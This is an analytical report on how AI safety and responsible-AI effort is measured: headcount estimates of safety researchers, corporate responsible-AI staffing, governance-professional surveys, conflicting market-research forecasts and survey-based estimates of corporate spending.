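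Public counts can't include research that companies don't publish. Semafor observed that OpenAI was not a major contributor in ETO's data, and that large technology companies had been publishing less since ChatGPT made their results commercially valuable. The Almanac's current list of the ten companies with the most safety articles still includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. It does include Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts and appliances, with 93 articles. The Chinese search company Baidu is tenth with 76, so OpenAI and Anthropic can each have at most 76 in the Almanac's count.

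## Counts of people: safety researchers, ethics researchers and responsible-AI staff

Counts of people can include those who don't publish, whom paper counts leave out. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles, but both appear in the 2025 estimate of about 1,100 FTEs working on AI safety. That estimate is meant to be narrow. Broader counts come from companies' own reports and from surveys of compliance professionals, and most include anyone with some responsibility for AI, however little time they spend on it.

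### A list of organizations and a guess for each

The 2025 estimator worked in three steps.

1. The estimator looked for organizations with ordinary Google searches and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. This produced 70 organizations that do technical research and 45 that work on policy, governance or advocacy.
2. The estimator visited the organizations' websites and put a number of FTEs on each. At many of the non-technical ones only some of the staff work on AI safety, so this step also required a guess about their share.
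3. The estimator added up the numbers. The technical list came to 645 FTEs, or 620 without the organizations that had closed, and the non-technical list came to 489. The sum is 1,109, which the estimator rounded to 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, and Anthropic and the nonprofit Apart Research with 40 each. Apart Research is on the list a second time, with 10, which looks like a mistake. Each entry is a single number with no range, although the uncertainty must be large. For comparison, the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

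The same estimator counted about 400 FTEs in 2022, 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Some of the growth since then is clearly real, because 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in 2025 are at organizations or branches that started in 2023 or later, including 50 at the European AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. The other 294, nearly three times the 2022 non-technical total, are at older organizations. Some of these organizations have grown, but the estimator also seems to have used broader criteria. The 2022 estimate covered only researchers, and its definition of AI safety explicitly excluded nearer-term problems such as AI bias. The 2025 list includes 79 FTEs at organizations labeled as advocacy, 20 of them at the protest group Pause AI.

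The clearest case is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at the University of Cambridge. In 2022 readers objected that few people there worked on AI safety, and the estimator cut the center's count from 10 to 5 and then to 4. In the 2025 list, the center's count is 25. One of the 2022 readers reviewed the whole non-technical list and thought the total should be about 55 instead of 93, mainly because several of the organizations had broader missions than AI safety.

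### Ethics organizations inside the narrow count

Four entries on the 2025 list have a broad remit that includes a good deal of AI ethics: the Leverhulme Centre (25 FTEs), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15), the AI Now Institute (15) and Stanford HAI (5). Together they have 60 FTEs, about 12% of the non-technical total. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society in Britain, and the AI Now Institute is best known for criticizing the technology industry's power.

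A commenter who works at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the kind of advanced AI the estimate covers. The rest covers a wide range of governance, ethics and humanities topics. The commenter expected something similar at other broad organizations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. A quarter of 25 is about 6, which is close to the 4 the estimator settled on in 2022.

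The table applies that quarter to all four organizations and to the European AI Office. The Office has the largest entry on the non-technical list, and it helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which covers fundamental rights as well as safety.

| Treatment | Non-technical FTEs | All FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 489 | 1,109 |
| A quarter of each of the four | 444 | 1,064 |
| Without the four | 429 | 1,049 |
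| A quarter of each of the four and of the AI Office | about 407 | about 1,027 |

Even the largest of these adjustments lowers the total by only about 7%. The adjustments may also be too large, because the estimator had already tried to count only staff who work on AI safety. If the center's 25 already reflects such a discount, taking a quarter of it would discount the same people twice. However, the estimator conceded that some discounts were probably too small and offered to lower the Leverhulme figure.

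### People the list leaves out

Leaving people out probably affects the estimate more than including ethics staff does. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, pointed out that the method counts people who work at AI safety organizations. Some of those people do other work, which makes the figure too high. But many academics work on AI safety, some full time, without belonging to an organization that uses the name, and the commenter expected their omission to outweigh the overcount.

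The list gives the Berkeley group 10 FTEs, but the commenter, who could check this number directly, put the technical staff alone at 18. The difference is larger than the whole entry for Stanford HAI. The commenter also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and that university initiatives called "responsible AI", such as one at Carnegie Mellon, might belong on the list, depending on the definition.

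The estimator agreed with the main criticism and gave the example of a self-described language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. The estimate leaves out such people. The conference papers suggest there are many of them, since most of the recent ones on safety had no visible link to a known safety organization.

The closest thing to a headcount of academic ethics researchers is the number of authors. Roytburg and Miller's author counts don't measure how much time anyone spent on ethics, so comparing them with 1,109 FTEs can't show which field is larger. Attendance at FAccT would be an even looser measure, since people can attend a conference without doing any research.

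### Responsible-AI staff at Microsoft

Microsoft, which is on neither of the estimator's lists, said in 2023 that it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. Of these, 129 worked on nothing else, and for the rest it was a core part of a job in policy, engineering, research, sales or another function. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put the total at over 400, more than half of whom worked on responsible AI full time.

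| | 2023 post | May 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on responsible AI | nearly 350 | over 400 |
| Full time | 129 | over 200 |
| As part of another job | about 220 | about 200 or fewer |

The number of full-time staff rose by more than half, while the total rose by about a sixth. Microsoft must therefore have moved some people from part-time to full-time duty, or replaced them with full-time staff. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reports that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. Over the same period, in 2023, Microsoft dissolved its Ethics and Society team, which specialized in the subject.

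The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a short analysis by an advocacy group, converts the 400 people into roughly 300 FTEs, a figure that follows from assuming that 200 work full time and 200 half time. The half-time figure is a guess. If the second 200 spent a tenth of their time on this work, the total would be 220. The group also compared its 300 with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023, and concluded that at most about 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsibility.

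Adding 220 to 300 FTEs from this one company would raise the 2025 estimate by 20% to 27%, while removing the four broad ethics organizations would lower it by only 5%. Including corporate staff therefore changes the estimate much more than excluding a few research institutes.

Some people in Microsoft's responsible-AI community would belong even in a narrow count. The community includes the company's AI Red Team. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes outside testing for biological, chemical and cyber weapons risks and an updated company framework that covers loss of control. The figure of 400 also includes people who run training courses, review products for privacy problems or help customers comply with the law.

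It is also hard to say who belongs to such a community. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes several layers of staff. Corporate vice presidents answer for their groups' compliance, division leads run the processes, and "champions" help colleagues apply the company's rules. There were over 140 champions according to the 2024 report. Below them are employees who have only taken the annual ethics training, which includes a section on responsible AI and which 99% of the workforce had completed. A company could count any of these layers and truthfully describe the total as people involved in responsible AI.

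In its 2026 account of people and processes, Microsoft describes this structure by role but gives no headcount. It does report that between July 2025 and June 2026 staff handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, such as systems that decide who gets priority for health care. Those figures can't be converted into full-time equivalents without knowing how long a review takes, and a quick check of a minor feature probably takes far less time than an assessment of a medical system.

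### Surveys of AI governance professionals

AI governance is the usual corporate name for setting rules for AI, checking that employees follow them and complying with AI laws. The IAPP, a professional association that grew out of the privacy field, surveys the people who do this work. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) uses responses from more than 670 people in 45 countries, collected in spring 2024. Of their organizations, 77% were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that didn't yet use AI.

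The respondents' organizations expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year. This is a headcount rather than a number of full-time equivalents, as these people may also have other tasks. The average is well above what a typical organization expected because a few percent expected to need more than 40 people. About 78% gave a number between one and ten.

Fuelle and Sentinella also interpret the 9.8 figure in two ways. They first present it as the number of people an organization will have to assign to AI governance, but then treat the same answers as additional staff and conclude that only 10 of 671 organizations need nobody new. A company that has six people on AI governance and answers "ten" would end up with ten under the first reading and sixteen under the second. Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a vendor's summary of later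 IAPP research, repeats the second reading more strongly, saying that only 1.5% of organizations are satisfied with their staffing.

Multiplying the 9.8 figure by the number of companies in the world would not give a reliable global total. About 71% of the respondents worked for organizations with at least 1,000 employees, and 11% for organizations with more than 80,000, so the survey mostly describes large employers. Respondents to such surveys are also unusually likely to work for organizations with a governance program. For instance, the survey behind IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) went to the association's own members.

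Case studies in the 2025 report show how much a company's count depends on whom it includes. Mastercard has a small core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists, who consult other specialists, such as intellectual-property lawyers, when a project needs them. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, has "data stewards" in each part of the business who help colleagues complete AI impact assessments. Any TELUS employee can also join a team that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and a "Responsible AI Squad" of engineers, policy staff and risk staff meets every month. A count of people working on AI governance would include someone who only attends that meeting for an hour or two, which is about one-hundredth of an FTE.

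Most AI governance professionals also work in another field, usually privacy. More than 1,600 people answered the survey for IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025). According to Captain Compliance, 36% of them had AI responsibilities, and 98% of that group also worked on privacy. That is roughly 575 people with AI duties, only about a dozen of whom had no privacy duties. The 36% covers only the association's survey respondents, so it doesn't show how many AI governance professionals there are worldwide.

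The overlap means the number of people with AI duties can rise without anyone being hired. ISACA (2026), an association for technology audit and risk specialists, found that the median privacy team among its respondents had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. If a company's team shrank by that much and the remaining five all took on some AI work, five more people would be counted in a survey of AI governance, even though the company employed three fewer.

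Counting people instead of full-time equivalents (FTEs) can make a total much larger. Suppose 5,000 large companies each have ten people who spend a tenth of their time on AI governance. That is 50,000 people but 5,000 FTEs. The first figure is about 45 times the 2025 estimate for AI safety, and the second is less than five times as large as that estimate.

### The AI Index figure of 17%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states in the highlights at the start of its responsible-AI chapter that "AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025". A reader would naturally take this to mean that there were 17% more such jobs than in 2024.

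The chart behind the highlight measures something different: which function business leaders said had primary responsibility for AI governance in their organization. In the survey, by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 17% chose dedicated AI governance roles in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. The 17% is therefore a share of organizations, and the increase was three percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms. Because both shares are rounded, the relative increase could be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

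An exactly 17% relative increase is therefore possible, but it would be in the share of organizations, not the number of jobs. A company counts once whether it has one AI governance officer or fifty, if the officers have primary responsibility. A company where fifty specialists report to the head of information security doesn't count at all. The total number of specialists could have risen faster than the share, or fallen.

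In the same chart, information security was the function named most often as in charge of AI governance in 2025, at 21%. Risk and compliance came next, rising from 13% to 19%, twice the increase for dedicated roles. In most of the organizations that Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed, none of which were in China, the function in charge of AI governance already had other responsibilities.

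## Market-research figures for "responsible AI"

Market-research firms estimate the responsible-AI market at $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion in 2026, and most of their forecasts imply more than $9 billion by 2030. The category is broad, covering bias testing, privacy, documentation, legal compliance and some security work.

### How a market size is built

An analyst who sizes a market usually takes four steps.

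1. Define the category. MarketsandMarkets includes governance platforms, bias audits and filters on a language model's output, and excludes general risk-management software that has no features specific to AI.
2. Estimate what vendors earn from it. A bottom-up estimate adds up the revenue of individual vendors, while a top-down estimate takes a share of some larger market.
3. Split the total into segments, such as regions, industries and types of product.
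4. Project the total forward with a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly growth that would turn the starting figure into the final one.

Spending on responsible AI is hard to measure when it is bundled into other products. Cervicorn Consulting notes in *Responsible AI Market* that Microsoft, Amazon and Google build responsible-AI features into their cloud services. If a company pays $1 million a year for a cloud AI service that includes bias checks and output filters, an analyst could count none of that, a small share of it or the whole million, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which. The same problem affects estimates for AI in general. Forrester's *Artificial Intelligence Software Growth Will Fall Below Current Investor Projections* (2020) forecast an AI software market of $37 billion by 2025, when investors expected $150 billion to $200 billion. Forrester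 thought vendors would add AI to products they already sold, which would hold back sales of separate AI applications.

Definitions of revenue can also be broad. The Business Research Company's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Global Market Report 2026* counts money from "sales, grants, or donations" as revenue and includes hardware such as secure data storage in the market.

The projection itself is one line of arithmetic:

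future size = present size × (1 + CAGR)^years

MarketsandMarkets forecasts growth from $1.92 billion in 2025 to $17.25 billion in 2032, at an annual rate of 37%. Seven years of growth at that rate gives 1.92 × 1.37^7, or about $17.4 billion, which is close to the forecast. The numbers only fit if growth starts from the 2025 figure, although the firm describes the rate as running "from 2026 to 2032", which looks like six years. Over six years, the same forecast would require a rate of 44%.

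Current reports on responsible AI include annual growth rates of 19.7%, 37% and 50.4%, and the differences between them compound over time. In ten years, a $2 billion market would grow to about $12 billion at the lowest rate, $47 billion at the middle rate and $118 billion at the highest.

### Six forecasts projected to 2030

Five firms sell the six reports compared here. Besides the three firms already mentioned, Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence sells *Responsible AI Market* (2026), and Stratistics MRC sells two overlapping reports, *Responsible AI Market Forecasts to 2032* (2025) and *Responsible AI Solutions Market Forecasts to 2034* (2026). Where a firm gives no figure for a year, the last two columns of the table show one calculated with the formula.

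| Report | First figure | Last figure | CAGR | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets | $1.92 billion (2025) | $17.25 billion (2032) | 37% | $2.6 billion | $9.3 billion |
| The Business Research Company | $2.72 billion (2026) | $10.15 billion (2030) | 39.0% | $2.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Stratistics MRC, "Responsible AI" | $1.37 billion (2025) | $23.8 billion (2032) | 50.4% | $2.1 billion | $10.5 billion |
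| Stratistics MRC, "Responsible AI Solutions" | $2.29 billion (2026) | $45.6 billion (2034) | 45.3% | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Cervicorn | $1.42 billion (2025) | $68.93 billion (2035) | 47.6% | $2.1 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Knowledge Sourcing | $1.3 billion (2026) | $3.2 billion (2031) | 19.7% | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

The forecasts' final-year figures range from $3.2 billion to $68.93 billion, a factor of more than 20. Much of that gap arises because the forecasts end in different years, from 2030 to 2035. For 2030, the highest forecast is about four times the lowest, and five of the six forecasts are between $9.3 billion and $10.5 billion.

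Knowledge Sourcing is the outlier. Its figure for 2026 is a little under two-thirds of the one in Stratistics' first report. The gap widens by 2030, when its figure is a quarter of Stratistics', because Stratistics assumes more than twice the growth rate.

The other five firms' estimates meet at around $10 billion in 2030 because the firms with the lowest starting figures use the highest growth rates, and the estimates diverge again after that. This may be a coincidence, or the firms may have looked at each other's totals. Their public descriptions don't explain their methods well enough to tell, so the agreement is weak evidence that $10 billion is right.

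All of the forecasts also depend on future events, especially regulation. MarketsandMarkets expects each legal deadline to trigger purchases, and in its September 2026 description it presents a provisional agreement to change the timetable of the EU's AI Act as a reason for urgency. The amendment was already in force by then. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), so some buyers may delay their purchases.

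### What the money buys

MarketsandMarkets divides the market into seven kinds of product. Governance platforms, which earn the most, keep a list of a company's AI systems, compare each one with the rules that apply to it, and store evidence for auditors. The other six check the models that banks use, test for bias, watch for changes in a system's behavior after release, filter the output of language models, attack systems to find weaknesses, and look for AI tools that employees use without permission.

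New York City's Local Law 144, a fairness rule for hiring software, creates recurring revenue for AI ethics work. It requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited for bias before using it and every year afterward, and to publish the results. The vendor Holistic AI sells these audits, which test whether a tool disadvantages applicants by race, ethnicity or gender.

Cervicorn publishes a share of revenue for each application. The dollar amounts below apply those shares to its total of $1.42 billion for 2025.

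| Application | Share | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance and reporting | 22.4% | $318 million |
| Fraud detection and risk analytics | 18.9% | $268 million |
| Generative-AI governance and language-model monitoring | 14.7% | $209 million |
| Customer experience and personalization | 12.1% | $172 million |
| Healthcare and clinical decision support | 10.5% | $149 million |
| Content moderation and safety | 8.6% | $122 million |
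| Recruitment and HR decisions | 6.5% | $92 million |
| Autonomous systems and robotics | 6.3% | $89 million |

Cervicorn's "fraud detection" row could count tools that check whether a bank's fraud detector is fair, or it could count the fraud detector itself. The rows for personalization, healthcare, recruitment and robotics are ambiguous in the same way. If all five rows cover ordinary uses of AI, 54% of the market has little to do with making AI responsible, and the rest is worth about $650 million.

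Very little of this spending clearly relates to catastrophic risk. Red-teaming, output filters and controls on AI agents come closest. A filter can block requests for help with a biological weapon as well as requests for customers' addresses. MarketsandMarkets describes a new group of products that limit which tools an agent may use and what data it may change, and determine what happens when it exceeds its authority. Researchers in AI control study similar restrictions. But a bank probably buys these products to prevent leaks, fines and embarrassing mistakes. MarketsandMarkets gives no public revenue figure for any of its product groups.

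In Cervicorn's figures, language-model monitoring and content moderation together come to $331 million, which is a rough ceiling on vendor revenue from work aimed at severe harm. The actual figure is presumably far smaller, because Cervicorn attributes the demand for monitoring to concerns such as false statements, misinformation, copyright, security weaknesses and biased output. Vendor revenue excludes the safety tests that AI companies run on their own models, which come out of in-house budgets.

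### Narrower markets: AI governance and AI security

Gartner, a research and advisory company, uses a narrower category, AI governance. In *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (February 2026), it expects spending on AI governance to reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030. AI governance platforms keep an inventory of AI systems, enforce a company's rules while the systems run, and collect evidence for regulators. Growth from $492 million to $1 billion in four years is a CAGR of about 19%, half the rate that MarketsandMarkets uses for responsible AI.

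In August, Gartner (2026) published a forecast for a separate market it calls "securing AI". It expects the market to total $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Segment of securing AI | Spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million |
| AI usage control | $433 million |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million |
| AI gateways | $251 million |
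| Other | $1,368 million |

AI governance platforms appear here too, at $275 million instead of $492 million. Gartner may have cut its estimate, or this table may include only the part of the category that relates to security. The August announcement doesn't mention the earlier figure or define "other", which makes up 48% of the market.

These totals also overlap with the responsible-AI market. MarketsandMarkets includes governance platforms and security testing, so adding its total to Gartner's $2.8 billion would count some purchases twice.

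Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion for off-the-shelf AI governance software in 2030, while Gartner's figure is just over $1 billion. The two firms must define the category very differently. At 30% annual growth, Forrester's forecast implies about $5.5 billion for 2026, roughly 11 times Gartner's February figure for that year.

Estimates for years that have already ended differ even more. Fortune Business Insights' *AI Governance Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* values AI governance at $249 million in 2025. The highest estimate, in MarketPublishers' *Global AI Governance Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2026-2032*, is $6.4 billion, more than 25 times as much. Global Market Insights' *AI Governance Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) gives $839 million. Estimates from the same firm can also differ. 360iResearch's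 *AI Governance Market by Component, Governance Layers, Organization Size, Deployment, End-Use* gives $1.19 billion for 2025, while its *AI Governance Market* gives $664 million.

Growth rates therefore explain only part of the uncertainty. These firms don't agree on how large the market was last year.

### Categories that don't fit together

The Business Research Company's estimates for several related markets can't all be parts of a single market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation Tools Global Market Report 2026* values documentation tools at $1.92 billion in 2025. The firm values the entire responsible-AI market that year at $1.96 billion, which would leave $40 million worldwide for bias detection, privacy tools, consulting and hardware combined.

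The Business Research Company lists explainability as one of five functions within responsible AI, yet its *Explainable AI Global Market Report* puts the explainable AI market at $9.73 billion in 2025, about five times the firm's figure for responsible AI as a whole. The same report attributes past growth in explainable AI to demand for augmented-reality and virtual-reality devices and their displays, a passage that looks as if it came from a report on a different product. For 2024, the firm's estimate is $8.1 billion, while Global Insight Services' *Explainable AI Market Analysis and Forecast to 2034* gives $11 million, less than one seven-hundredth as much.

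A charitable explanation is that each report counts the full price of any product with the relevant feature. Reports on three different markets could then each count the full price of a $300,000 platform that documents models, explains their decisions and tests them for bias. Each total might be defensible on its own, but it would be a mistake to add them or treat one as a share of another.

Stratistics MRC's two market reports overlap in the same way. Both cover bias tools, explainability, privacy, monitoring and consulting. The first report's market-size figure for 2026 is $2.1 billion, and the second's starting figure is $2.29 billion. Banking and insurance come first in one report's list of customers and aren't named in the other's. Stratistics lists a new line of IBM data-storage systems among recent developments in responsible AI.

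Some reports also have problems with their own arithmetic or labels:

- Cervicorn calls Asia-Pacific the fastest-growing region, but its dollar figures give the region 22.7% of the market in both 2025 and 2035. Every other region keeps its share too, so they all grow at the same rate.
- MarketsandMarkets' regional figures for 2025 are exactly 40%, 30%, 22% and 8% of the total, apart from rounding to the nearest million. An analyst who had added up sales region by region would be unlikely to get four whole percentages.
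- An earlier Knowledge Sourcing report, *Responsible AI Market* (2025–2030), gives $435 million as the size in 2020 and again as the size in 2025. Its stated growth rate of 20.13% fits only the first date, and elsewhere the same page gives the rate as 17.89%. Another Knowledge Sourcing edition has $942 million for 2025.
- The Business Research Company's *AI Governance Global Market Report 2026* (2026) forecasts $2.63 billion for 2030 in its summary and more than $3 billion in its first sentence.

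### Undisclosed methods and the seller's interest

The firms publish totals but keep most of the method for paying customers. MarketsandMarkets' table of contents lists both a bottom-up and a top-down estimate, but its public description includes neither vendor revenues nor the number of customers. A customer count would help check the total. If customers bought only large platforms, at the $100,000 to $500,000 a year the firm gives as the price, $1.92 billion would buy between 3,840 and 19,200 subscriptions.

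In September 2026, MarketsandMarkets' responsible-AI report was available only for pre-order, so its headline figures were circulating before buyers could examine the study behind them. The full report may contain better evidence.

Firms that sell these reports also gain from large forecasts. The Business Research Company charges between $4,490 and $8,490 for its responsible-AI report, and MarketsandMarkets offers its own as a guide to choosing vendors and making investments. A company has more reason to pay for such advice if the market is forecast to grow ninefold than if it will barely grow. This is only a reason for suspicion, because other firms sell modest forecasts. 360iResearch, for example, gives a larger estimate for AI governance but a growth rate of only 8%.

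Press releases then spread the totals without the details. A radio station's website carried The Business Research Company's March 2026 announcement about responsible AI. The firm's April release on AI governance ends with a disclaimer that the findings are estimates and opinions, and that the firm can't always guarantee the accuracy of its sources. People who quote the headline figure will probably omit this disclaimer.

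Headlines can also lead readers to mistake a forecast for money already spent. The title of Gartner's February announcement refers to a "billion-dollar market", but the firm expects less than half a billion dollars in 2026. The error would be much larger with Cervicorn's figures, because its forecast for 2035 is more than 48 times its estimate for 2025.

Technavio, another research firm, often leads with the increase in a market instead of its size. Its *AI Governance Tools Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026) gives a "market opportunity" of $6.98 billion, which is the amount the firm expects the market to add between 2025 and 2030. At the forecast growth rate of 48.7% a year, the market would be 7.27 times as large after five years, an increase of 6.27 times its starting size. Dividing $6.98 billion by 6.27 gives a 2025 market of about $1.1 billion.

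### A forecast whose target year has passed

In *AI Governance Market Worth $316 Million by 2025* (2019), MarketsandMarkets forecast that the AI governance market would grow from $51 million in 2020 to $316 million in 2025, a target year that is now over. The firm sharply raised its forecast growth rate 18 months later in *AI Governance Industry Size*, then published a much larger estimate in *AI Governance Market* (2025).

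| Published | Starting figure | CAGR | Market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | $51 million (2020) | 44.3% | $316 million |
| March 2021 | $50 million (2020) | 65.5% | about $621 million (calculated) |
| January 2025 | $891 million (2024) | 45.3% | about $1,294 million (calculated) |

The firm's later figure is four times its 2019 forecast, but the category seems to have widened, which may account for some of the apparent growth. The 2019 and 2021 editions divided the category into platforms, software tools and services. The 2025 edition also names data-privacy tools and software for running AI models in production.

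Two estimates for 2025 from other firms are within 5% of what MarketsandMarkets predicted in 2019: $329 million in Cervicorn Consulting's *AI Governance Market* and $308 million in *AI Governance Market Size, Share & Trend Analysis Report* (2026), sold through MarketPublishers. The Business Research Company's *AI Governance Global Market Report 2025* gives a higher figure, $420 million. Without the vendors' actual revenue from AI governance, nobody outside these firms can tell whether the 2019 forecast was nearly exact or wrong by a factor of four.

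## What companies spend on their own responsible-AI programs

Vendor revenue leaves out what a company pays its own lawyers, engineers and risk managers to work on responsible AI. Survey answers published in 2026 suggest that the world's largest companies expect to spend at least $7 billion between them, more than twice the highest estimate of the responsible-AI vendor market for that year. The answers are too rough to give a precise total, and very little of the money seems to go to research.

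### What a program does

Suppose a bank wants to use a model that screens loan applications. Under a full responsible-AI program, its staff would take these steps:

1. They check the bank's AI policy, which names the people who may approve such a model and lists forbidden uses.
2. They enter the model in an inventory of every AI system the bank uses, with an owner and a risk rating.
3. They write an impact assessment.
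4. They compare the model's error rates across groups of applicants, and test whether it can reveal personal data.
5. They document the training data, the test results and the model's known limits.
6. They ask the bank's lawyers to check it against lending, privacy and AI law.
7. They monitor the model once it is in use, and record complaints and failures.

The consulting firm BCG, which advises companies on AI, reports that nearly a quarter of companies concentrate on basics such as policies and training, while 30% are pursuing fuller programs with monitoring and technical tools. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. It rates the average program at 2.3 on a four-level scale, where level 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and level 3 means all the necessary practices are in place.

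Companies' responsible-AI programs have become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated developer or followed a public embarrassment. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular testing procedures and specialized jobs, and at some companies good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. Some employees worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise that doesn't change the system.

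A formal requirement also doesn't guarantee a budget. Deng and colleagues found companies in finance, human resources and healthcare that required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the 161 studies used, so it mainly reflects how employees describe their own workplaces.

Fairness is a relatively small part of what these programs address. Stanford HAI's survey with McKinsey asked organizations which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were working to reduce.

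| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively work to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |

The share of organizations working on equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22% in a year, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. These figures don't measure spending, and a company might spend far more on one risk than on another. Still, a count of the AI safety field that includes corporate programs probably includes a lot of quality control and computer security along with the ethics.

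### What the largest companies expect to spend

The spending figures come from the same survey, whose results Stanford HAI labels 2025 and McKinsey labels 2026. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organizations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment.

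The question covered spending to put responsible AI into practice, including hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, and legal services. About 80% of organizations with less than $1 billion in revenue expected to invest under $5 million, compared with 18% of those with at least $30 billion.

The survey gives spending in ranges, so a cautious way to calculate an average is to assume that every company will spend the lowest amount in its range. The calculation for companies with at least $30 billion in revenue follows.

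| Expected investment | Share of companies | Lowest amount | Share × lowest amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 3% | $0 | $0 |
| $1–5 million | 15% | $1 million | $0.15 million |
| $5–10 million | 23% | $5 million | $1.15 million |
| $10–25 million | 18% | $10 million | $1.80 million |
| $25–50 million | 19% | $25 million | $4.75 million |
| $50 million or more | 22% | $50 million | $11.00 million |
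| **Total** | **100%** | | **$18.85 million** |

Fortune's Global 500 ranks the world's 500 largest companies by revenue (Fortune, 2026). The cutoff for the 2026 list was $33.2 billion, according to the trade-news site EnergyTrend (2026), so at least 500 companies have revenue above $30 billion. Multiplying 500 by $18.85 million gives about $9.4 billion.

That total applies the survey's average to Chinese companies, which the survey didn't cover. Sina Finance's *重磅！2026《财富》世界500强排行榜（搜索版）* (2026) counts 122 companies from China on the list, including those from Taiwan. Without them, 378 companies remain, and the estimate falls to about $7.1 billion. The 141 American companies alone would account for about $2.7 billion, roughly as much as the highest vendor-market estimate for 2026.

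Corporate spending can exceed the vendor market because most of it may not go to vendors. Suppose a bank spends $14 million on employees, $4 million on outside lawyers and $2 million on governance software for its program. A market-research firm that counts software sales would record only $2 million of the $20 million total.

### How reliable the estimate is

The average depends most on the open-ended top range, because companies that expect to spend $50 million or more are 22% of the group but contribute 58% of the average. If 60 of the roughly 500 respondents worked for companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, that 22% would be only 13 people, and the total would change by hundreds of millions of dollars if a few of them had answered differently.

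The answers are also expected budgets, which companies may later cut, and none of these figures comes from audited accounts. It is unclear from Stanford HAI's description whether the money is for one year or several. If respondents had a three-year program in mind, the $7.1 billion would be about $2.4 billion a year, and corporate spending would no longer be clearly larger than the vendor market.

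Companies with someone in charge of AI governance are probably more likely to have a budget for it. The Global 500 includes retailers, insurers and oil producers, and some of them may spend much less than the survey average. But if the amounts are annual, only about 144 of the 378 companies would have to spend that average, $18.85 million each, to equal the highest vendor estimate.

Spending figures are also hard to interpret because much of the work existed before anyone called it responsible AI. A bank, for example, already employs security staff and privacy lawyers. If it moves $10 million of their work into a responsible-AI budget, that budget grows even though the bank spends nothing extra.

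The method also leaves out some spending, because it uses the lowest amount in every range and ignores companies with less than $30 billion in revenue. Using the highest amount in each closed range, and only $50 million for the open-ended one, gives an average of $28.1 million and a total of $10.6 billion for the 378 companies. The result suggests that corporate programs could cost several billion dollars, but it isn't precise enough to show whether they cost $4 billion or $12 billion.

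McKinsey also found that organizations investing at least $25 million had more mature programs and were more likely to profit substantially from AI. It presents the spending as a cause of lasting value, but large companies that are skilled with technology may have more money for both AI and its governance. McKinsey also sells advice on these programs.

### How regulation drives the spending

In the survey, 60% of organizations named the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as an influence on their responsible-AI decisions, more than named any other law. Organizations also named the EU AI Act (43%) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems (36%). The share reporting no regulatory influence fell to 12%, from 17% a year earlier.

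In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, workers in Europe often said in interviews that they first learned about responsible AI through the GDPR, and privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared employees' priorities. Much of a responsible-AI budget may therefore go to privacy compliance, which ETO's definition of AI safety mostly excludes.

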